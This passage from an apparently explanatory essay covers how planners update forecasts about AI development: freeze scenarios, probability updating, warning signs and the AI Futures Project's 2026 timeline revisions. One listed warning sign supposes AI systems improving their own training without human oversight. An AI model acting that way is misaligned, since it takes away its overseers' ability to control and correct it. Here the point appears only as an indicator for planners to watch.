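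If c is 0.5, the index gains 35 points with a freeze. The expected gain across both cases is 39.9 points, and the chance of reaching the threshold is still 70 percent. If c is 0.9, the index gains 40.6 points with a freeze, which is enough to reach the threshold. The expected gain rises by less than two points, to 41.6, but the chance of reaching the threshold rises from 70 to 100 percent. A planner who cares about a threshold should therefore test several recovery rules, even if they barely change the expected gain.

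### Signs that should trigger a revision

Planners can update the probabilities of their branches as evidence arrives. Suppose the trend predicts that the index will gain 7 points in six months, the fast case, at double the speed, predicts 14, and random variation is typically about 4 points. If the index gains 13 points, the updating method that Hamilton describes raises the probability of the fast case from 20 to 43 percent. A second six-month gain of 13 points raises it to 69 percent. The planner could begin inexpensive preparations after the first gain and wait for the second before making large commitments.

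Forecasters also have to decide how quickly to abandon an old trend. Castle and colleagues explain that many standard models keep returning to the old average after a break, so their forecasts repeatedly miss in the same direction. One remedy is to rely more on the latest change. Castle and colleagues compare this to insurance because it makes forecasts less precise when no break has occurred.

The value of that insurance depends on how long a freeze lasts. A forecaster who always predicts 14 points a year makes one large error in a one-year freeze and four in a four-year freeze. A forecaster who expects each year's gain to equal the previous year's makes two in either case, one when the freeze starts and one when it ends. If a government announces an end date, it is better to use that date, allowing for extensions.

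A planner must also choose which signs to watch. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests for a change of regime in AI:

- Simple scaling models stop predicting performance in many fields.
- AI systems substantially improve their own training without human oversight.
- Harm grows faster than audits and other safeguards can reduce it.
- Computing power, energy and data no longer limit progress.
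- Workplaces, schools and laws are overwhelmed within months instead of adapting over years.

None of these tests would identify a coming freeze. A planner could watch for postponed training runs, talks on a slowdown and cancelled chip orders, as well as a draft law with a starting date, a court case that might overturn an existing restriction, or an accident serious enough to trigger emergency powers.

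Sarma and colleagues recommend using such signs to organise regular reassessment rather than as automatic tripwires. AI has already passed many milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and none led to a dramatic change in policy. The meaning of a milestone and the right response to it are also hard to know in advance. Some legal signs are clearer. For example, a company can decide beforehand to switch AI suppliers on the day a government suspends its current one.

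The AI Futures Project's forecasts during 2026 show why planners need both regular reviews and reviews after major news. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

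*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, was the first of a planned series of quarterly revisions. It moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because newly tested models had continued the fast growth in time horizons. After METR published its findings about Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues issued an extra update in November. They calculated that AI was already speeding up AI progress as much as *AI 2027* had projected for five months later. By then, a planner who had adopted a fixed lower growth rate of 65 percent of the scenario's pace in February would have been using dates that the forecasters no longer expected.
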